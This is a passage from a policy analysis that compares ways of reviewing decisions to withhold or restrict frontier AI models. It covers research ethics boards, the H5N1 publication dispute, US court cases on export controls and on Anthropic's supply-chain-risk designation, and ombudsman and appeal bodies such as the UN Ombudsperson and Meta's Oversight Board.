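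Kessler also told the committee that developers now know about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if its maker stays out of the formally voluntary process in Trump's executive order. If the alternative to joining is a letter that no other department has to approve, the lack of a required sign-off affects even developers who never receive a letter.

A modest reform would send every "is informed" letter about a frontier model to the Operating Committee within two or three days of issue, with the developer present. The order could stay in force in the meantime. This would have forced someone outside the Commerce Department to look at the June order while it still mattered, though it would not be independent review.

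### Research ethics boards

Institutional review boards, as research ethics boards are called in the United States, include people from outside government. Congress required them in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study. The US Public Health Service had followed hundreds of Black men, some of them with syphilis, since 1932. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men with the disease until the study was exposed.

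*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) summarises the rules for research ethics boards. A board has at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and nobody with a conflict of interest may take part. The board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. Nobody may begin a clinical trial of an experimental drug or device without the board's approval, and the board must review each study again at least once a year.

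To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, will ask for informed consent and will protect participants' privacy. It must also find that the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no similar test for weighing risks against benefits.

The boards' independence is weaker than their powers. Most belong to universities, so their members review colleagues' work. Others are private businesses, called "independent" because they are separate from the organisation doing the research. These boards earn their income from reviews, and a company that expects one board to be strict can go to another.

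### What happened when auditors tested them

In 2008 and early 2009, undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, tested the research ethics review system. According to Gregory Kutz, who presented the results to Congress, they invented a review board with made-up officers and a mailbox for an address, and advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board a plan to add one of its clinics to an ongoing trial that involved invasive surgery, and five other companies made inquiries. The fake board could have approved the plan without registering with any federal agency.

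The investigators also made up a company and a device to help women heal after surgery. They sent a trial plan to three real boards, along with a forged medical licence and a fake CV. Two of the boards asked so many technical questions that the investigators could not answer them. A member of one of these boards called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The third board asked for a simpler consent form and then approved the trial unanimously. Its minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The board had accepted a false statement that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device, though it could have checked this in a public database. None of the three boards questioned the forged licence or the CV.

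ProPublica identified the third board as Coast IRB of Colorado, which had approved major pharmaceutical companies' trials of experimental drugs. Coast admitted that it had been wrong to rely on its members' professional credentials, and it later closed.

Three boards are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, and the investigators deliberately picked boards that asked for little initial paperwork. But a company looking for an easy approval would choose a board the same way.

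The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also missed the deception, registering the fake board and approving the fake company's pledge to follow the ethics rules. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 such pledges a month, and they did not check whether the information was true.

A later review, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), found about 2,300 boards in the United States and very few inspections. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year, and at that rate it would need about 17 years to visit every board once. The HHS office that shares the job aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. Private boards' share of reviews of research on certain experimental drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, while the number of private boards fell, partly because private equity investors were merging them.

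GAO found that neither agency had ever assessed how well the boards protect people. It accepts that this is difficult, because nobody has a validated measure and the boards are only one of several safeguards. HHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to look for a measure. A new board for AI should probably record its predictions and the outcomes from the start, or its effectiveness could also go unassessed.

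### The bird-flu papers

The closest precedent for withholding a model concerns two scientific papers on the H5N1 bird-flu virus. In October 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted studies to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. Both scientists had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research.

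The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, for advice. Its members saw the value of knowing that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, which had been uncertain until then. But they feared that the details would let somebody else build the virus, so in December they recommended that the journals print the main findings without the details that could help an attacker. A blog post about Cohen's *A Flawed Flu Papers Process?* (2012) describes the recommendation as unanimous.

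The board met again behind closed doors on 29 and 30 March 2012. In between, the researchers had presented unpublished data and clarified their results at a World Health Organization meeting, and both had then revised their papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members read the revised papers, questioned the researchers, and heard from flu experts, public health officials, journal editors and security specialists. They also received unpublished data on the spread of the virus and a classified security briefing.

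This time all the members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, after some scientific clarifications.

The majority held that scientists should be free to publish unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause a significant danger soon, or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. They concluded that the revised papers would not immediately help an attacker, because the mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data might help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild, and worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding information they needed.

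Kawaoka thought this public health argument had been important. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports his explanation that the researchers had shown how few mutations separated circulating viruses from one that could spread this way.

The six dissenters read Fouchier's results differently. His altered virus appeared to them to be as deadly as the original, so they thought the paper would immediately help an attacker. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve along another path and existing surveillance was too poor to catch a fast-spreading strain in time. So much of the disagreement was over a factual question about one virus, which more experiments might have answered better than a vote.

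### The complaint about the second vote

One of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm, wrote a six-page letter to NIH that soon leaked. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he believed NIH officials had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers to produce the board's decision. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, but Maher reported the same accusation for *Nature* in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

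Osterholm complained that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. He stressed that he was not alleging a sinister motive. He wrote that nobody from front-line surveillance had tested the claim that publication would help them. He called the classified briefing one of the most "incomplete" he had ever heard, because it ignored careless scientists and possible attacks on livestock. Another dissenter, the retired judge Susan Ehrlich, said Osterholm had raised very valid points.

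NIH rejected nearly all of this in a reply described in CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Amy Patterson, the official responsible, wrote that the board had judged revised papers and had not been asked to reconsider its old advice. She said she had sent members the draft agenda a week before the meeting and could find no comment from Osterholm. She added that a WHO official and a Department of Agriculture official had covered surveillance, and that many members had found the briefing thorough.

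Osterholm and Patterson may both be partly right. The papers and the evidence had changed, and Osterholm voted to publish Kawaoka's paper. But NIH had paid for the research and organised the meeting to assess it. Even if its staff were fair, they should not have chosen the witnesses. The secrecy of the briefing made matters worse, because outsiders could not tell whether Osterholm or Patterson had described it accurately.

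The board could only advise, and its recommendations went to the director of NIH and the health secretary (NSABB, 2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, about seven months after he submitted it, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Both sides of the board agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive details only with people who had a legitimate need for them. The original advice in 2011 had depended on such a system, but officials concluded that they could not create one quickly, if at all. By March, the choice was therefore closer to publishing everything or withholding the details from health officials as well. AI developers can limit access more easily. Anthropic could let 50 organisations use Mythos Preview without giving any of them a copy, and it could end their access later, which a journal cannot do with a printed paper.

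### US policy on dangerous biology since then

The day before the board announced its second decision, the government issued a policy that required federal agencies to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. It was meant to catch problems before a paper was finished. More policies followed in 2014 and 2017, and a 2024 policy that combined the rules was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, Trump ordered officials on 5 May to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days.

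They missed that deadline, as Reason (2025) reported that September. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven listed ways, such as by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society.

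Research that might fall into this category has to go to a new "independent third-party review body". Its members will be officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement, and it must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It should give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, and report publicly once a year. But the agencies that fund the research also set up the body and make the final decisions, so it is not fully independent.

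The agencies had until about 18 October to create the new review. Funding for the research it would cover remains suspended until the review is in place, so a delay prolongs the suspension regardless of each project's merits.

Under the policy, the new body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists state that their work raises no concern. A reviewer of access decisions could copy this feature, because a board that sees only the cases people refer to it will miss the ones they would rather not discuss. The reviewer could pick some AI launches at random and ask the developer and the government whether officials had requested any limits.

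Critics mostly object to the breadth of the definitions. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a statement in which the American Society for Microbiology warned that they could stop work the country needs against outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it less clear what the government will fund. The government defines a "potential" danger as one that relevant experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", and two careful experts could easily disagree about whether a danger meets that standard.

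### Fitting a board to access decisions

Mixed membership is worth copying. A board for AI would need some members with security clearance, some who can judge a technical test and some who understand what hospitals or small software firms lose when they can't use a model. The conflicts of interest Osterholm complained about will be hard to avoid, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for developers or hope to. These experts could give evidence and answer questions without voting. Neither the developer nor the department that issued a restriction should choose the witnesses.

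An AI board could also use written criteria. The biosecurity board asked whether publication would give an attacker serious help soon, and an AI board could ask the same about access to a model. It would then need to weigh risks against benefits, as ethics boards do. Because wording like "non-trivial likelihood" leaves much open to interpretation, the board should also publish short accounts of its decisions, including dissenters' reasons, so that later applicants can see how it applies the criteria. The biosecurity board did this well in 2012.

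Deadlines are a sound idea, but the existing ones are far too long. Even the 30-day track for urgent biological research would have outlasted both the June order and OpenAI's restricted preview. A board for AI could give departments two days to comment, then publish a preliminary view within a week of starting its review. It should keep the licensing rule that a department's silence counts as no objection, because otherwise the slowest department would determine how long the review takes.

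Escalation is useful if the people affected can start it, so the developer should be able to take a restriction order to the next level. Under the export licensing rules, only government departments can do this. Someone outside the executive branch also has to make the final decision, or the dispute will end with the president whose officials imposed the restriction.

Prior approval is a poor fit for frontier models. An ethics board can require it because delaying a trial by a month usually does limited harm, and because the board is protecting particular people who will be asked for their consent. A board reviewing models cannot ask the potential victims of a cyberattack for consent. Requiring a board's approval before any model launches would also amount to the mandatory licensing that Trump's executive order avoids. The biological policy avoids mandatory licensing by attaching conditions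 to federal grants, but frontier developers do not depend on grants.

Developers should also not be able to choose among competing boards, although drug companies can. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one board could hear every case and would soon know enough to compare one with another.

The bird-flu case is the best guide for decisions to withhold a model. The board recommended a restriction, reconsidered when the evidence changed and advised lifting it, though it could never force a journal to publish. When a board for AI accepts a decision to withhold, it could commit to a second review, perhaps after three months or as soon as a competitor releases a similar model. If the board then advised wider access, a developer that refused would have to explain why in public.

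## Courts as reviewers

The boards in the previous section either only gave advice or answered to the officials whose decisions they reviewed. US federal judges can set aside a government order and punish officials who ignore the ruling. They serve for life, and Congress cannot cut their salaries, so a president who dislikes a ruling can do little except appeal. Judges take no money from developers and, unlike METR or UK AISI, do not need a developer's goodwill to see evidence. They normally publish their reasons.

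Courts can make the government produce its evidence too. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, officials had to file the record behind it. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California called that record "slim" in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. No comparable record for Lutnick's June order has become public.

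But US law keeps most disputes over access to a model out of court.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions he cited. Section 744.22 of the regulations covers military-intelligence activity by users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

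Neither provision fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries and uses, but the letter covered every foreign national and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The ECRA provision helps the government more, because it expressly allows officials to impose a control by telling a company that it needs a licence. But the same part of ECRA requires officials to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process with a public comment period. A secret letter sent without warning is hard to reconcile with that requirement, unless officials had already completed the process.

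There must also be an export. Sending a copy of a model abroad would count, and under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States would too. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, and never sees the model's source code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The Harvard Law Review describes calling an exchange with Fable 5 a release as "a considerable stretch."

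The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of this practice, known as distillation. But the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chat count as a release if object code doesn't count as one just because someone might reconstruct the source code from it.

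*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as any "information necessary" to develop or use the items they control, which include some cyberattack tools. An answer that contains a working attack might therefore be controlled technology, and Anthropic does send its model's answers to users. But this argument supports controlling only the dangerous answers. To justify cutting off a foreign accountant who uses the model for spreadsheets, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers. Whether they could was the central factual question in the June dispute.

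Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but far from certain. He points out that in January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House apparently thought that existing law did not cover such use, though a bill from one chamber is weak evidence of what an older law means.

The order's legal basis was strongest where it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from handling the weights. Rozenshtein notes that this could also have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce probably exceeded its authority by applying the order to ordinary users, but someone would have to win a court ruling to establish that.

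### What export law leaves for a judge to decide

Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. In the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), Congress exempted export controls from the APA's judicial review provisions. A company therefore cannot sue under those provisions on the ground that the Commerce Department ignored evidence or explained its decision badly.

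A challenger can still argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside its legal powers, but the test is very strict. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court required the challenger to show that an agency had acted entirely beyond its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. The Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. A judge who thought Commerce had probably misread the word "release" could therefore still have to leave the order in force.

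The company can also argue that the order violated the Constitution, for example by punishing it for its opinions or denying it a fair procedure. In such a case the court does not directly review whether the model was dangerous, but the evidence of danger still matters because an order issued without good reason looks more like a punishment.

The Cato Institute objected that the June order was unannounced and unforeseeable and had a doubtful legal basis. It also argued that officials should have sent similar letters to other developers with comparable models. A judge might treat the decision to single out Anthropic as evidence of retaliation, but could do much less about an order that was merely unwise.

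### Legion Legaltech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company and Anthropic customer, challenged the order in the federal trial court in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after Lutnick's letter. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral" to its platform. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

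To have standing in a US federal court, Legion had to show an injury that the government had caused and that a ruling could repair. The injury was clear, but the government could have argued that Lutnick had excluded only foreigners and that Anthropic had chosen to cut off everyone else. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* describes Legion's two answers. Legion employed developers in Canada, whom the order covered directly, and it said Anthropic had acted only "under threat of enforcement consequences". A judge would probably have accepted this. Anthropic also wanted to restore access, so a ruling against the order would have helped Legion.

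OpenAI's customers would have had a harder time challenging the White House's request to limit GPT-5.6. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users lacked standing to challenge officials' pressure on platforms, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. OpenAI similarly gave its own reasons for a phased release.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. This created a mootness problem for the case, because a court cannot continue once it has nothing left to remedy.

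Courts make exceptions for defendants who voluntarily stop the challenged conduct but could resume it, and for disputes that always end too soon for a court to decide them. Legion could have cited the warning that Kessler, the head of BIS, gave developers in July. But the second exception would have required Legion to show that it was itself reasonably likely to face such an order again.

Legion dropped its suit once access returned, so no judge ruled on it. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm on 31 July, says the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce could therefore send another letter on the same legal theory.

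### Bernstein and the publication of code

An earlier dispute over export controls shows when a developer might have a free speech claim. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, including its source code. The State Department treated the code as a munition and told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, so the First Amendment protects it. It also held that officials could not require a licence to publish under a system that gave them almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no court review.

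A developer who publishes a model's code and weights could make a similar argument. The argument would be weaker for the weights than for the code, because people do not read billions of numbers to learn what the author thinks. It would be weaker still for Fable 5, since Anthropic sold access to the model without publishing it.

*Bernstein* is also not binding. The appeals court withdrew the ruling later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing.

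### Ralls and the right to answer evidence

In 2012, Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a US Navy training range. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. By statute, no court could review his decision.

Ralls sued anyway. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the statute did not prevent a judge from reviewing whether the procedure had been fair. The court said the Constitution entitled Ralls to know about the planned action, see the unclassified evidence behind it and have a chance to rebut it.

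This would have been useful to Anthropic in June. The Amazon researchers' report may well have been unclassified, since a private company produced it. But Ralls already owned the wind farm companies, and the government could have argued that nobody has a protected right to export. Anthropic could have answered that the order also destroyed its business with American customers.

Winning this point would not have ended the restriction, because a company that wins under *Ralls* gets to argue its case to the officials, who can reach the same decision again. Ralls and the government settled in 2015, before any court had ruled on whether the wind farms were a danger.

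### The supply-chain risk cases

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon show how judges treat national security claims about an AI company. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to let it be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

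Hegseth had used two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 9 March 2026 it filed one case with Lin in San Francisco and another with the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

Lin, of the Northern District of California, suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but she compared its stated fear with its conduct. Days before the measures, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, saying it was essential to national security, and after them his department continued to negotiate a contract. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, which violated the First Amendment. The only major claim Anthropic lost was that Trump had exceeded his legal authority (*ultra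 vires*).

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the exclusion. Restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, and a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. He held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

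The judges drew opposite conclusions from the difficulty of predicting a model's behaviour. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so she saw no reason to single out Anthropic. At the hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, also called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But she and Katsas suggested that this unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the company, could justify treating Claude as a risk.

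The disagreement was partly over the meaning of the second statute. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority did not require a bad motive for a company to count as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who had also written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion.

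The courts also differed on procedure. Lin held that the government should have heard from Anthropic before excluding it, because the government had shown no urgency. The D.C. Circuit accepted prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards. If the D.C. Circuit's view prevails, a developer may have to obey an urgent restriction order before it can respond to the evidence.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

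These cases may understate how closely a judge would examine an order like the one in June. The government has wide freedom to choose its own suppliers, but the June order stopped Anthropic from selling to private customers. But Lin could apply the Administrative Procedure Act, which cannot be used to challenge export controls.

### When a developer refuses to sell

A European bank that Anthropic turned away from Mythos Preview would have had even weaker grounds to sue in a US court, because companies have no general duty to deal with anyone. The Supreme Court recognised a seller's right to choose its customers in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) and reaffirmed it in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004).

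Competition law makes a narrow exception. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and would not sell its rival lift tickets even at the normal price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had given up profitable sales to hurt the smaller one. In *Trinko*, the Court described that case as at or near the limit of liability. The bank's claim would fail on almost every point, because the bank did not compete with Anthropic and had never been able to buy Mythos.

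A security firm that competes with CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, might have a stronger case if it could prove that they had agreed with Anthropic to exclude it. Courts are stricter about agreements to shut out a competitor than about one company's refusal to sell. There is no public evidence of such an agreement.

Discrimination law covers only certain reasons for a refusal. Federal law forbids companies from refusing a contract because of race, and California's Unruh Act adds other grounds, including religion, sex and citizenship. A developer can still refuse a customer whose software is unimportant or whose security is poor. An existing customer could sue for breach of contract, but developers often reserve the right to change or suspend their services.

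### Courts in the European Union

A developer in the EU would have two months to sue in the General Court in Luxembourg over a Commission order restricting its model, and could appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges could annul the order if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential rule of procedure, misread the law or misused its power. The Commission must give reasons for its order. EU law has no equivalent of ECRA's exemption for these decisions. The Court of Justice can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act.

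On technical questions, EU judges normally look for a "manifest error". They check that the evidence is accurate and supports the conclusion, but do not repeat the Commission's assessment. The Commission's powers over frontier models are new, so it is unclear how much of a capability test the judges would examine.

Customers would usually lack standing, because they must show that the order affects them directly and individually, in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. The Luxembourg courts could not review a US government restriction order or a developer's own decision to withhold a model. The bank could bring a competition claim in a national court, but would face a demanding test there too.

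### Expertise and speed

Few judges could tell whether a method of bypassing a model's safeguards is serious. That is a reasonable ground for deferring to officials, but a weak one if the officials did not consult their own testers. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert but rarely do.

Judges might be able to use experts more freely in export control cases than in ordinary challenges to agency decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge normally considers only the record the agency had before it. The Northern District of California noted that this limit does not apply to constitutional claims, which are among the few claims that export law allows.

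Speed is a bigger problem, as the main cases show:

| Case | Filed | Emergency relief | Main ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* | February 1995 | None that settled the dispute | Appeal decided after about four years |
| *Ralls* | September 2012 | None that settled the dispute | Appeal decided after 22 months |
| Anthropic in San Francisco | 9 March 2026 | Granted after 17 days | After 171 days |
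| Anthropic in Washington | 9 March 2026 | Refused after 30 days | After 200 days |
| Legion | 23 June 2026 | None before the order ended a week later | None |

Lin's injunction was quick by legal standards but came 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures, ten of which passed before Anthropic sued. At the same pace, an injunction against the June order would have come on 9 July, nine days after Lutnick withdrew the order. EU judges are no faster. The president of the General Court can suspend a decision within weeks, or sooner in an emergency, but a full judgment usually takes more than a year.

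A US judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or even hours. But in June, the judge would have had to decide before an expert could test anything, and the government would have warned of foreign military intelligence. When the Washington court refused emergency relief in April, it weighed the military's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A hospital that had lost a tool for finding software flaws would have given a judge more to weigh against the government's concerns.

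Congress could make courts more useful by giving one court a deadline of about a week and a standing list of security-cleared experts, and by restoring ordinary judicial review of export controls on models. The FRONTIER Act's delay before most court challenges would make them less useful.

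## Ombudsmen and appeal boards

A European bank that wants Mythos Preview would probably lose in court, and even a sympathetic judge could do little for it short of ordering Anthropic to sell. A milder option is an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about an organisation, sees its files and recommends a remedy, usually without the power to order one. Sweden created the office in 1809, and many governments have copied it. Complaining is normally free, and the ombudsman gathers most of the evidence.

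An ombudsman who cannot order a release suits decisions to withhold a model, because this avoids the objection to compelled release. A bank that was refused access could still learn whether Anthropic had followed its own criteria, misread the application or accepted a very similar bank. Security teams can now apply for access, so there will be refusals to complain about. Some will probably be plain mistakes, which a developer has little reason to defend once somebody points them out.

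An ombudsman's recommendation is less effective against a restriction order, because Lutnick could have read the criticism in June and left the order in force.

An ombudsman needs a right to see the developer's file on a decision. The developer could grant this by contract, or a legislature could require it. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can demand documents from banks, and its decisions bind them if the customer accepts.

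### The UN sanctions list

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations that it associates with Islamic State (ISIL) and Al-Qaida. Governments must freeze the assets of everyone on the list and stop listed people from travelling. Much of the evidence is secret, and nobody hears the person's side before the listing. The EU's top court objected to this in 2008, and the next year the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal.

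The Ombudsperson asks governments for their evidence, interviews the petitioner and reports to the committee that runs the list on whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. If he recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless the committee agrees by consensus to keep it or a member takes the case to the Security Council, so disagreement within the committee helps the petitioner.

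This rule gives a recommendation considerable force, and legislators could copy it in a law on AI. If an ombudsman advised ending a restriction order, the order could lapse after a few days unless the secretary personally renewed it and published reasons.

The office had accepted 111 petitions by 26 September 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). The committee had decided 102 cases that went through the whole process, granting 71 requests (about 70%) and refusing 31. This was a very small caseload for an office that had existed for well over a decade. Richard Malanjum, the Ombudsperson, suspected that many people on the list did not know about his office.

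The two most recent cases each took more than 13 months, including six months spent collecting information from governments. Seven governments never answered. A slow review is worth having for someone whose assets might otherwise stay frozen for life, but a frontier model could be obsolete before the review ends.

Malanjum also complained that his office lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat, which administers it. He stressed that he reviews only whether a listing is justified now, not the original decision. An ombudsman for AI should likewise ask whether withholding a model is justified now. For a short restriction order, it would be better to examine the original decision too, since the order may have ended before the ombudsman reports.

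### The classification appeals panel

Anyone can ask a US agency to declassify a particular document. If the agency refuses or takes too long, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Its members are senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, plus one appointed by the national security adviser, according to the National Archives' *NARA and Declassification*. The panel can order an agency to release a document, though the head of the agency may appeal to the president.

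The panel decides by majority, so one department cannot keep a document secret by itself. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) reports that the panel had reviewed more than 2,400 documents by the end of fiscal year 2015. The panel released more information from over 1,800 of them, including 694 in full. The rate varies widely from year to year. ISCAP (2019) reported releasing more information from 112 of 145 documents (77%) in fiscal 2018 but only 47 of 88 (53%) the next year.

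These figures are high for a panel made up entirely of government officials, and they suggest that officials do sometimes overrule each other. The export licensing committees have a similar membership, but only a department can escalate a case there, whereas a member of the public can bring one to this panel. The subject matter probably also helps, since few presidents care much about a memorandum from 1968, while the White House cared a great deal about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A similar panel might correct a careless restriction order but struggle with one that the president wanted.

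The panel's worst problem is its backlog. In fiscal 2019 it received 60 appeals and decided 24, leaving 1,286 waiting, up from 221 in 2010. At that pace it would need more than 50 years to clear the backlog even if nobody filed another appeal. An appeal board for access decisions would need either a firm deadline and enough staff to meet it, or permission to choose its cases.

### Meta's Oversight Board

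The Oversight Board is the closest of these bodies to a reviewer of decisions to withhold AI models, because it reviews a private company's decisions. Meta set it up after scandals over privacy and Facebook's role in violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The board's members, about 20 people from around the world, choose cases from users' appeals and Meta's referrals. Meta has agreed to follow their decisions on whether a post stays up. They also recommend changes to Meta's rules, and Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but may reject the recommendations.

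*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two members of Meta's board, reports that the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations at least in part.

The second figure is generous. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a similar one, 74% of 317 recommendations, which counts work in progress and work that Meta says it already does. By August 2025, published information confirmed that Meta had fully carried out 60 recommendations and partly carried out 47, about a third of the total. Meta had reported progress on another 89, some of which it may have finished since. An ombudsman for AI should publish both numbers, because a developer can easily accept a recommendation and then do little about it.

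Even so, in the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Yoshino said he now thinks the Board's recommendations have had more effect than its binding decisions. Before joining, he had kept asking whether the decisions would be binding. Many of the binding decisions fixed obvious errors, while the recommendations dealt with their causes. For example, Meta began labelling AI-generated content after the Board advised it to. This is encouraging for a reviewer who can only advise, but Yoshino is describing his own institution, and the Board is not purely advisory, since Meta has promised to follow its decisions on individual posts.

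A case from 2023 shows the difference between the two powers. The Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents. Meta complied, even though Yoshino and his colleagues feared that Hun Sen might block Facebook in response. The Board also recommended suspending his account, and Meta refused.

Critics object that Meta's Oversight Board reviews too few cases. It received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or one for about every 8,600 appeals. Kate Klonick, a law professor who watched Meta set up the Board, thinks the criticism is misguided because many of the errors are simple and Meta is willing to reverse them. Her argument is weaker for access to frontier models, where there are far fewer applicants and each refusal matters more. A reviewer could probably hear most complaints from organisations.

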